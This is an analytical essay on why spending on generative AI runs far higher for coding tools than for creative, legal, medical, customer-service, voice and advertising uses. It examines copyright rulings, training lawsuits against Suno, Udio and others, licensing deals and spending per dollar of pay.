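US copyright law protects only what a human author creates. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that anything made entirely by AI has no copyright. People who use AI as an aid keep the copyright in what they contribute, such as a drawing that is still recognisable in the finished picture. Writing a prompt is not enough to give the user copyright in the output, because the tools available in January 2025 gave users too little control over the details.

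The Office had already applied this reasoning in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney. It accepted the author's copyright in the text and in the arrangement of the pages, but not in the individual pictures.

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named a program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, two courts agreed with it, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but sets no precedent of its own. The ruling is narrow because Thaler did not claim to have contributed anything as an author.

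Most people who use image generators contribute something to the picture, and a case in Colorado may show how much they must contribute to own the copyright. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney and won a state fair prize with it in 2022. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the US Copyright Office asked Allen to leave the Midjourney-generated parts out of his claim, and rejected the application when he refused. The court had not ruled by July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* described the dispute. If Allen wins, people who work carefully with prompts may own the copyright in their pictures.

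Ownership matters more in art and music than in programming because much of the value of a song or a character is the right to exclude others. Suppose a toy company invents a cartoon fox and lets a lunchbox maker use it for 8% of sales. On sales of $5 million, the toy company earns $400,000 a year. If a generator drew the fox and nobody owns the drawing, the lunchbox maker can copy it for nothing. (Trademark law may stop rivals from using the fox as a brand, but that is narrower protection.)

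A bakery chain benefits from its flour-ordering program by using it, not by licensing it. The code stays on the chain's own computers, so rivals couldn't copy it even without copyright protection. Companies that sell software to the public rely more on copyright, but they can also keep the source code secret or run the program on their own servers.

Many buyers of creative work don't need exclusive rights either. A parent who makes a lullaby has no reason to stop others from singing it, and a furniture shop may use a picture of a sofa for only six weeks. Suno tells paying subscribers that they own their songs but warns that the songs may not qualify for copyright, according to Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?*. It had two million subscribers despite this warning.

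Doubts about ownership probably deter mainly film studios, record labels and game companies, which expect to earn money from the same work for decades. They can protect the final version by having people make it and using a generator only for early sketches, but they then save less labour and have less reason to pay much for the tool.

### The lawsuits over training

American AI companies usually defend training as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original.

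Claims of market harm are harder for makers of song generators to answer than for makers of coding tools, because generated songs compete with the recordings that the model learned from. Record labels argue that a flood of such songs harms them through market dilution, even if no single song copies a particular recording. Much of the code that coding models learned from was already free to use, so its authors had fewer sales to lose, though a company such as Tailwind can lose customers for its paid products.

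The main cases are at different stages:

| Company sued | Who sued | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Suno | Universal Music and Sony Music | Two suits in Boston; lawyers have until June 2027 to ask for a ruling on fair use in the first |
| Udio, a rival song generator | Sony Music | Second suit filed in July 2026; Universal and Warner settled in 2025 |
| Midjourney | Disney, Universal's film studio and Warner Bros. Discovery | Suits filed in June and September 2025 |
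| Stability AI, maker of Stable Diffusion | Getty Images | Getty lost most of its UK case in November 2025 |
| Stability AI, Midjourney and others | A group of artists | In August 2024 a US judge let the main copyright claims go ahead |
| GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, over Copilot | Programmers | A judge dismissed most claims by mid-2024 and allowed an appeal on one of them |

Getty's defeat in the UK did not settle whether training is lawful, because Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial. It could not show that Stability AI had trained the model there. The judge ruled that the model itself was not an illegal copy, because it does not store the photographs. Getty won only a limited point about generated pictures that included its watermark.

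In the Copilot case, which began in November 2022, programmers complained that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit and licence notices that its authors require. They never made an ordinary claim of copyright infringement, and the part of the case that survived concerned breaches of the open-source licences. Open-source authors have usually given everyone permission to copy their code on certain conditions, whereas record labels have given no such permission.

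Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal, according to *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026). Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reports that the new suit covers about 30,000 tracks.

### Suno's settlement and the claims that remain

Suno, a creative toolmaker, has settled with some copyright owners but still faces large claims from others. Warner Music, Universal and Sony had all sued it, and it settled with Warner in November 2025. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Shulman (2025) promised models built on licensed music, and new products in which Warner's artists could choose to offer their voices, names and songs for money.

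Suno later signed deals with two other music companies, BMG and Believe. On 9 September 2026 it launched its v6 models and began retiring all earlier ones, as it had agreed to do in the Warner settlement. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and data about users' preferences, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

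Warner has settled with Suno, but court records show that Universal has not. Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), which links to the complaint. Stanciuc had reported in June 2026 that Universal had settled with Suno, but Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) mentioned only Warner's settlement with Suno and said that Universal had settled with Udio.

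The second suit is far larger than the first. The first, from June 2024, listed 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not tell the labels what it had trained on. After the labels' lawyers gained access to the training data, they listed 60,202 more in the second. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the highest amounts for deliberate infringement. The first suit therefore put at most $84 million at stake, just over three months of Suno's revenue at its February run rate. The second could cost Suno between $45 million and $9.0 billion, and the higher figure equals 30 years of revenue at that rate. Courts rarely award the maximum, which a company of Suno's size could not survive.

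Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube but argues that training on it was fair use. The labels say that Suno broke a separate law by bypassing YouTube's download protection. They also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 model on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). One possible route is the preference data, if users gave it while comparing songs from the older models.

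On 30 October, Suno asked the judge to pause the labels' second suit until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The judge set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for the motions in the first case, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Settling with every record label would not end Suno's legal trouble. Songwriters and music publishers hold separate rights in the same songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a case against Suno in Munich in July 2026. Similar organizations have sued in Denmark and Canada. The publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that could exceed $1 billion. The singer Jason Isbell and three other artists also accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses.

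The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal in June over money from their AI settlements, as Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports. The musicians who played on a recording can therefore remain dissatisfied even when the label accepts a licence.

### How licences and legal risk affect sales

A licence fee reduces the seller's profit, but it lowers sales only if it leads to higher prices or a worse product. Suno and Warner have not published their terms, but if copyright owners received 30% of Suno's revenue, Suno would keep $7 of a $10 subscription. It would have to charge $14.29 to keep $10, and some hobbyists would cancel. If it left the price at $10, its customers would spend as much as before.

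Restrictions on the product have been easier to see than higher prices. Suno's Pro subscribers get enough credits to make about 500 songs a month, and they used to be able to download as many as they liked. Since 3 September 2026 they have been limited to 20 downloads a month, and Premier subscribers to 60, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Both plans now work out at 50 cents a download for subscribers who use their full allowance. Subscribers can buy more downloads, and Premier subscribers who work in Suno's professional editing program have no limit, so the change mainly affects people who want to export many simple songs.

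Udio went further and turned off downloads altogether after its October 2025 deal with Universal, according to Udio's *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership*. It also doubled the monthly credits on its Standard plan, but credits are little use to someone who wants to put the music in a film. Companies would pay little for a coding tool with the same restriction, because programmers could look at their code but not install it.

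Licences can also increase revenue, though this benefit is still mostly unrealised. A fan may pay more to make a song with a favourite singer's voice than with an invented one, and a company with permission to offer that voice has less competition from free generators.

Legal risk can put off buyers as well as raise sellers' costs. If a generated picture in an advertisement had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $100,000 claim, the expected cost would be $100, or 2,000 times the five cents it cost to make the picture. Advertisements are public, so the artist whose work the picture resembles may see it. A few copied lines of code in a bakery's ordering program are much less likely to be noticed.

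Some sellers take over this risk by offering an indemnity, a promise to pay a customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues over the output. Adobe began offering one to business customers in 2023 for Firefly, which it had trained mainly on licensed stock pictures and works no longer in copyright. Microsoft offered one that year to paying customers of its AI assistants, including GitHub Copilot, if they used its built-in safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic followed for their business customers. These promises have exceptions, such as for customers who copy something on purpose, but they let a cautious company buy AI tools for images or for code.

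A rough comparison of Adobe and Midjourney suggests that legal fears are not the main thing holding back sales of AI image generators. Midjourney trained on pictures from the internet without artists' permission, yet its 2024 revenue was similar to the annualized revenue that Adobe's standalone AI products, including the legally safer Firefly app, had reached by September 2025. Firefly should have done far better than Midjourney if legal fears were the main obstacle. Although the comparison understates demand for Firefly, because Adobe also sells access to it inside Photoshop, buyers clearly did not abandon Midjourney over its greater legal risk.

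### What writers, performers and artists have won

In 2023, strikes by Hollywood writers and actors produced some of the first union contracts with detailed AI terms. Under the Writers Guild of America's agreement, a studio cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. It also cannot give a writer a generated script and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, which removes much of the financial incentive to generate scripts. Writers may still use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

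The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of real performers. Studios must get the performer's consent and pay for the use. Video game performers went on strike in July 2024 and ratified a contract with similar protections a year later. That contract also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't replace striking performers with their replicas.

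Such terms reduce what employers can save, but they cover only companies that have signed them. They don't protect a freelance illustrator whose client uses Midjourney or stop a studio from generating the background of a scene.

Some companies have set their own rules for generative AI. Netflix's 2025 guidance to production partners requires written approval for riskier uses, such as generated material in the finished programme or changes to an actor's performance. Producers who need permission for each use will probably buy less generative AI. But rules could also increase routine use, because cautious staff would know what is allowed.

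Game companies can lose sales or prizes for using generated art. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two awards from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a popular role-playing game, because its makers had used some generated images during development, even though they had already replaced them. Generated code attracts less attention. Steam's revised disclosure rules are aimed at content that players see or hear, not at tools that make development more efficient, such as coding assistants.

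Suno has tried to reduce opposition with money. Houghton (2026), in *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit*, reports that the company offered independent artists cash grants in June 2026, the same week that prominent lawyers joined a suit against it. By then, more than 1,800 independent artists were supporting class actions against Suno and Udio, according to Reuters.

### Do programmers object less?

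Programmers use AI heavily, but many don't trust it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site that has lost much of its traffic to AI, so its users may be less friendly to AI than most programmers.

Artists and programmers in the games industry often work for the same companies, which allows a closer comparison of their views. The Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey found that 52% of respondents thought generative AI was harming the industry, up from 30% a year earlier. The share was 64% among visual and technical artists and 59% among programmers, a small gap compared with the gap in AI sales between art and programming. Games are an unusual part of programming, with many recent layoffs, but the result suggests that dislike of AI is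 not enough to keep programmers or their employers from buying it.

Programmers have less to gain from a copyright fight than songwriters, who may depend on royalties for decades. An employer normally owns the code its employees write, so salaried programmers receive no royalties and lose none when a model trains on it. Few American programmers belong to a union, so most have no easy way to negotiate limits on AI even if they want them.

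Opposition also has less effect on sales when employers choose the tools. A freelance artist can refuse to buy an image generator, but a programmer who dislikes coding agents may still have to use the one her company pays for. Many salaried artists are in the same position, so opposition from artists should lower sales to freelancers more than sales to large companies.

### Can copyright explain the gap?

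Coding tools offer a direct test of whether legal disputes explain the weaker sales of generative AI in art and music, because their sellers also trained on other people's work and were sued. Programmers sued over GitHub Copilot five months after it went on general sale, but business spending on coding tools still grew about 60-fold between 2024 and September 2026.

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. That is far more than Suno has ever earned, but only about 9% of what Anthropic received from usage billing and subscriptions in the first half of 2026.

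Round Hill is seeking up to $1 billion each from Suno and Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide. That is about 11 days of revenue for Anthropic at its early 2026 rate, but more than three years of revenue for Suno at its February rate. The same legal claim is therefore much more dangerous to a creative company, partly because creative companies earn so little. Legal problems reduce sales, and low sales also make the legal problems worse.

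Copyright law still constrains music tools more than coding tools. The Copilot plaintiffs had a weaker claim than the labels have, and nobody has forced a coding company to retire its products or limit how much code a customer may take away. But spending on coding was already far ahead when Suno introduced its download limits and retired its old models in September 2026.

Suno also grew quickly while the labels were suing it, and it raised more than $400 million in June, before the second suit. Menlo Ventures was one of the investors, so it has money in both markets.

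Comparing similar products with and without legal trouble would give stronger evidence, but few such pairs exist. Businesses spend $34.0 billion a year on coding tools, while the middle estimate of creative spending is $4.8 billion. Legal problems and opposition could explain the whole gap only if they were preventing 86% of the creative spending that would otherwise occur. If they were preventing half of it, removing them would raise creative spending to $9.6 billion, and coding would still receive 3.5 times as much.

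Even half is probably too high for hobbyists, most of whom don't need ownership or an indemnity. Half is more plausible for studios and labels, which have the most valuable rights to protect and the most to lose from a dispute with their own artists. A ruling for Suno in 2027 might encourage these companies to buy more, but it would not give hobbyists more money to spend on songs. A ruling against Suno could bankrupt it or force it to license more music.

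## What law, medicine, customer service and synthetic voice show about the reasons

Code and art differ in pay, ease of checking, demand, authorship and legal risk, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters most. Other fields combine these features differently. Lawyers are highly paid, but no test can show that a contract is sound. Call centre staff earn little, and a company can easily see whether a caller got a refund. Synthetic voice and advertising are partly creative fields with many business customers.

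### Law and medicine

Expensive labour is not enough to sell AI tools. Lawyers and doctors earn more per hour than software developers on average, but in 2025 businesses spent $650 million on AI for law and $1.5 billion on AI for healthcare, according to Tully and colleagues, compared with $4.0 billion on coding tools.

Menlo Ventures puts spending on AI in healthcare at $3.7 billion a year by September 2026. That figure excludes the AI laboratories' own products, so it is comparable to the $10 billion that businesses spent on coding tools from other sellers, not to the full $34.0 billion. On that basis, coding received 2.7 times as much as healthcare. If spending on law grew as fast as spending on healthcare or on all non-coding applications, it reached between $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion.

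Dividing spending by total pay shows how well tools sell relative to the labour they might save. The pay figures in the last three rows of this table are rough estimates.

| Occupations | Total US pay per year | Business spending on AI tools, September 2026 | Spending per $100 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $250 billion | $34.0 billion | $14 |
| Designers, animators and fine artists | $25 billion | about $2.6 billion | $10 |
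| Customer service representatives | about $120 billion | $2.7 billion | $2 |
| Lawyers | about $140 billion | $1.6–1.9 billion | $1 |
| Doctors and registered nurses | about $500 billion | $3.7 billion | 70 cents |

The last column compares worldwide spending with American pay, so it is useful only for comparing fields. Surprisingly, creative tools earn nearly as much as coding tools for each dollar of pay, and several times as much as legal or medical tools. Even the low estimate of $1.6 billion for design and creator tools comes to $6 per $100 of pay.

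The table understates how well AI has sold in law and medicine. First, lawyers and doctors also use general chatbots, which Menlo counts separately. If law firms accounted for 5% of the $25.0 billion that businesses spend on chatbots, the figure for law would rise from $1 to about $2 per $100 of pay. Second, much of a nurse's work is physical, and software can't save her that time. Tully and colleagues say clinicians spend about one hour on documentation for every five hours of care. If AI can help only with that hour, the relevant pay is about $83 billion, and healthcare spending on AI comes to $4.40 per $100 of pay. Even with these adjustments, both fields lag well behind coding and art.

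In law, part of the reason is probably the time it takes to check the work. An agent can read a 60-page lease in minutes, but a lawyer can be confident that it found every dangerous clause only if she reads the lease too. If she needs four hours to review the lease without the agent and three to check the agent's work, she saves only a quarter of her time.

Skipping the check can lose more money than it saves. Suppose that in one lease out of 500, the agent misses a clause the lawyer would have caught, and each miss costs the client $200,000. The average loss is $400 a lease, while the three hours saved are worth $270 at $90 an hour. The lawyer also remains responsible for her work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

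Charging by the hour gives many law firms another reason to hesitate. A tool that saves five hours at $400 an hour takes $2,000 off the client's bill, and the firm loses that money unless it finds other work to fill the time. Illustrators face the same problem at lower rates. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving, as does a company that employs its own lawyers.

Medicine's best-selling AI product, the ambient scribe, avoids most of these problems. It listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Tully and colleagues estimate that scribes brought in $600 million in 2025, or 40% of all healthcare spending on AI, and that they cut documentation time by more than half. A doctor who spends eight hours of a 48-hour week on notes would save at least four hours a week, worth about $2,000 a month at $120 an hour. The doctor was in the room, so she can check the draft against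 her memory in a minute or two. An error in a note can be serious, but she is more likely to notice it than to notice a mistake in a diagnosis she could not have made herself.

Hospitals are also slow buyers. Tully and colleagues blame regulation and long purchasing procedures, though they say paperwork and staff shortages have recently made hospitals keener on AI. In 2025, healthcare spending on AI more than tripled from $450 million, while spending on coding tools grew sevenfold.

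Hospital staff have less freedom than programmers to try a tool before their employer buys it, because pasting patients' records into a chatbot might break privacy law. Many lawyers and doctors also work in small practices, which may be slower to adopt AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 54% of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were expanding AI across the business in 2026, compared with a third of smaller ones.

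### Customer service

Customer service representatives in the United States earn about $20 an hour, less than a third of what developers earn. But business spending on AI for their work rose from $630 million in 2025 to $2.7 billion in September 2026, according to SaaStr. That is more than twice the figure for marketing tools, which had started slightly ahead. (Menlo calls the category "customer success", which can also mean keeping existing clients happy, but Sierra and Decagon, the leading sellers that SaaStr names, make agents that answer customers' questions.)

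Strong AI sales therefore don't require high hourly pay. Total pay matters more, and there are so many customer service representatives that together they earn more than eight times as much as employed graphic designers. Spending on AI per dollar of pay is still much lower in customer service than for creative tools, so AI has only begun to enter this large market.

Customer service suits an agent because the work is repetitive. A telephone company may get the same question about a bill thousands of times a day. If writing and testing the agent's instructions costs $50,000 and the agent then handles 500,000 calls, that preparation adds ten cents to the cost of each call. A publisher uses the instructions for a book cover only once, so it can't spread the cost of writing them in the same way.

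The company can also measure the results. Its systems record whether a refund went through, whether the caller asked for a person and whether she called again that week. Sacra's *ElevenLabs*, a company profile for investors, describes an AI agent in the Czech Republic that takes about 5,000 calls a day and resolves about 85% of them without human help. If each resolved call takes six minutes, the agent does 425 hours of work a day, worth $8,500 at American pay. The true share resolved may be lower, because a caller who gives up in frustration can look much the same in the records as one who got an answer.

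An agent that fails 15% of the time would be dangerous in a law firm, where nobody could tell which of its contract reviews were wrong without checking all of them. In a call centre, many failures are obvious because the caller asks for a person, and a representative takes over. The company can therefore benefit from an unreliable agent without paying someone to supervise every call.

Growth in demand probably adds less to AI sales in customer service than in programming. Few people would call their insurer more often just because each call costs the insurer less. But some calls go unanswered, and Sacra reports that an AI agent in Midland, Texas, is expected to reduce missed calls by about 7,000 a month. Answering those calls is work that nobody was doing before.

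### Synthetic voice

Synthetic speech is audio, like generated music, and businesses buy it for telephone calls, narration and dubbing. If audio itself were hard to sell, synthetic speech would sell poorly for all three uses. ElevenLabs, the largest of the synthetic voice companies whose revenue was given earlier, sells for all three.

ElevenLabs started with creators and publishers and later added agents for large businesses, according to Stripe, which handles its billing. In May the company announced that its annual recurring revenue had grown from $350 million at the end of 2025 to over $500 million four months later, and attributed the growth to businesses using voice agents (ElevenLabs, 2026). *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the figure had reached $700 million by November. Suno's most recent published figure,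 from February, is $300 million.

ElevenLabs (2026) announced in September that large businesses now provide 55% of its revenue, which would be $385 million a year at the November rate. The company's agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, in which people renew insurance policies, change phone plans and book medical appointments. Conversations had tripled since February, and revenue from agents had more than tripled. Revenue therefore kept up with the amount of work done, as it does for coding agents but not for most pictures.

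ElevenLabs has not said how much the agents earn, but its other figures set a limit. Total revenue was running at about $400 million a year in February and at no more than $700 million in September. If no other product shrank, agents added at most $300 million. Tripling by adding $300 million means growing from $150 million to $450 million, so agents earned at most $450 million a year, or 58 cents per conversation. Even a third of that would be 19 cents per conversation, compared with the roughly two cents Adobe received for each Firefly image.

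The same calculation leaves at least $250 million a year for everything else, which includes narration, dubbing, speech tools for programmers and music. Creative audio is therefore a real business, but its seller can capture very little of what the work used to cost. Sacra says that traditional dubbing costs $100 or more a minute, and that ElevenLabs has charged about 16 cents a minute for generated speech. For a 90-minute film, that is at least $9,000 compared with $14.40, so the seller receives less than 0.2% of the old price. (The comparison exaggerates the saving, because somebody still has to translate the script and check the timing.)

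A six-minute call handled by a person at $20 an hour costs $2 in wages. ElevenLabs' limit of 58 cents per conversation is 29% of that. Sacra describes voice agents as 70% cheaper than people, which would put the price at about 60 cents. Neither figure is precise, but sellers clearly charge a much larger share of the old cost for a call than for dubbing a film. A business that handles calls with AI has to connect the agent to its booking and payment systems and rely on it all day, so it has little reason to switch to a rival for a slightly cheaper voice.

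According to Music Business Worldwide, ElevenLabs also competes with Suno in selling generated songs. Sacra reports that it trained its latest music model only on licensed music, and that in May 2026 it cut prices by up to half. People made nearly 14 million songs with its music service for programmers between August 2025 and late 2026. Even if ElevenLabs had earned a dollar per song, which is surely too much, the total would be only 2% of its current annual revenue. Its music product doesn't have Suno's legal problems, yet it is still small next to telephone agents. But ElevenLabs entered music later than Suno, so the small total is only weak evidence that copyright matters little.

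Authorship matters in some of this work. ElevenLabs licenses the voices of the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey, and customers pay for those voices because they recognise them. Someone renewing car insurance may prefer to talk to a person, but she wouldn't pay extra to hear a particular one. People will pay for machine-made sound, and the strongest growth has come from uses where it helps complete a routine task. However, ElevenLabs has an interest in stressing those uses, because it is now negotiating with investors, who tend to value business customers highly.

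### Advertising

Advertising is a useful test of the checking explanation, because advertisers can measure whether a picture works. A shop can show two versions of an advertisement to similar groups of people and count the clicks, but this is much slower than running code. If 1% of viewers click on one picture and 1.2% on the other, the shop needs about 22,000 views of each before the difference is twice its standard error. At $5 per thousand views, 44,000 views cost $220. The shop would have spent most of that money on advertising anyway, but the test is too expensive for a café with a $100 budget.

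Advertisers use generative AI heavily. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported that 9 million small businesses used at least one of the company's generative tools to make advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to PPC Land, the figure was 8 million a quarter earlier, up from 4 million before that. The number of advertisers using Meta's image generator more than doubled in the second quarter.

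Meta also said that its Advantage+ tools had passed $75 billion in run-rate revenue, more than twice what businesses spend on AI for coding. The $75 billion is what advertisers pay to have their advertisements shown, not what they spend on generated pictures, so it doesn't show that generative AI sells better in art than in code. Advantage+ also chooses the audience, the placement and the budget, and Meta (2025) described an earlier figure of $60 billion as money "going through" its automated tools.

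But some of the money depends on the pictures. If a better picture makes an advertisement more profitable, the shop can afford to buy more views, and Meta earns more without charging for the generator. Meta's advertising brought in $59.4 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of about $238 billion. If generated pictures and text produced 1% of that, they would be worth $2.4 billion a year to Meta, nearly as much as the middle estimate of all business spending on design and creator tools. They would have to produce 14% to match spending on coding tools. Google and Amazon offer advertisers similar generators, so the hidden revenue across the industry must be larger than Meta's alone.

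The published results don't show whether 1% is too high or too low. Meta's main example is Underneat, an Indian clothing brand whose customers made 13% more purchases after it adopted Advantage+. The features Meta listed were for choosing audiences, placements and budgets, not for making pictures. Meta also reported an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook from better predictions of what people would click on.

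Meta does charge for its customer service agents, which more than a million businesses use each week to answer questions or complete sales. It charges through subscriptions and by volume, and expects to move towards charging only when an agent achieves a result. A company that sells advertising space has good reason to give away pictures, because better pictures help it sell the space. So although advertising has measurable results, paying businesses and millions of users, companies that sell only creative tools still get little of the money.

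### Comparing the fields

In this table, M marks a measured figure, including Menlo's survey-based estimates and companies' own accounts, and J marks a judgment or rough estimate.

| Field | Hourly pay | Ease of checking | Elasticity of demand | Importance of authorship | Legal obstacles | AI spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | $71 (M) | High (J) | Slightly above one (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | $34.0 billion (M) |
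| Art and design | $34 for designers (M) | High for simple pictures, low for large projects (J) | About one for businesses, lower for audiences (J) | High for songs, low for stock pictures (J) | Moderate (J) | about $2.6 billion from businesses (J) |
| Law | about $90 (J) | Low (J) | Moderate (J) | Low (J) | High (J) | $1.6–1.9 billion (J) |
| Medicine | about $45 for nurses, over $100 for doctors (J) | High for notes, low for diagnoses (J) | Moderate (J) | Moderate (J) | High (J) | $3.7 billion (M) |
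| Customer service | about $20 (J) | High (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | $2.7 billion (M) |
| Synthetic voice | about $20 for telephone staff, more for actors (J) | High for calls, moderate for narration (J) | Low for calls, higher for dubbing (J) | Low for calls, high for famous voices (J) | Moderate (J) | $700 million at one seller (M) |
| Advertising | $34 for designers (M) | Moderate (J) | About one (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | $1.2 billion for marketing tools (M), bundled tools unknown |

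Hourly pay alone doesn't explain how much a field spends on AI. The clearest counterexample is law, which spends far less than programming even though lawyers earn more. The total value of a field's working time explains most of the difference between coding and art, but it predicts much higher spending in law and medicine than businesses report. Spending must also depend on how much of that time a tool can save.

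Easy checking seems to be part of the reason. The best-selling products in medicine and customer service do work that the buyer can judge easily, while contract review is slow to judge and is in a field where spending is low. But advertising shows that measurable results don't guarantee revenue for toolmakers. A clear result helps most when the seller can charge for it, as with a resolved customer service call, and no rival or platform is giving the tool away.

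Who keeps the saving matters in nearly every field. Law firms that bill by the hour lose revenue when they work faster, film-makers keep almost all the saving from cheap dubbing, and Meta recovers the cost of its generators through advertising. Comparing uses within ElevenLabs and within Meta is especially useful because the company stays the same. In both, the agents that handle customers bring in money directly, while creative tools earn less or come bundled with something else.

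Objections to machine authorship look less important, since people don't read leases for the author's personality, yet legal AI still sells poorly for the amount of labour involved. Copyright also looks like a weak explanation, because ElevenLabs' music is licensed but still small in scale. Other legal obstacles, particularly liability for mistakes and rules on patients' data, could still plausibly slow sales, but they affect law and medicine more than art. Elasticity of demand is the least tested of the six reasons, because every entry in its column is a judgment.

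Comparing these seven fields can rule out simple explanations, but it can't show how much each reason contributes. A formula with a weight for each of the six reasons plus a constant would have seven adjustable numbers, so it could fit seven spending figures perfectly even if the reasons had nothing to do with spending. The fields also overlap, since ElevenLabs' telephone agents belong to both synthetic voice and customer service. Many of the entries could also change if someone measured them.
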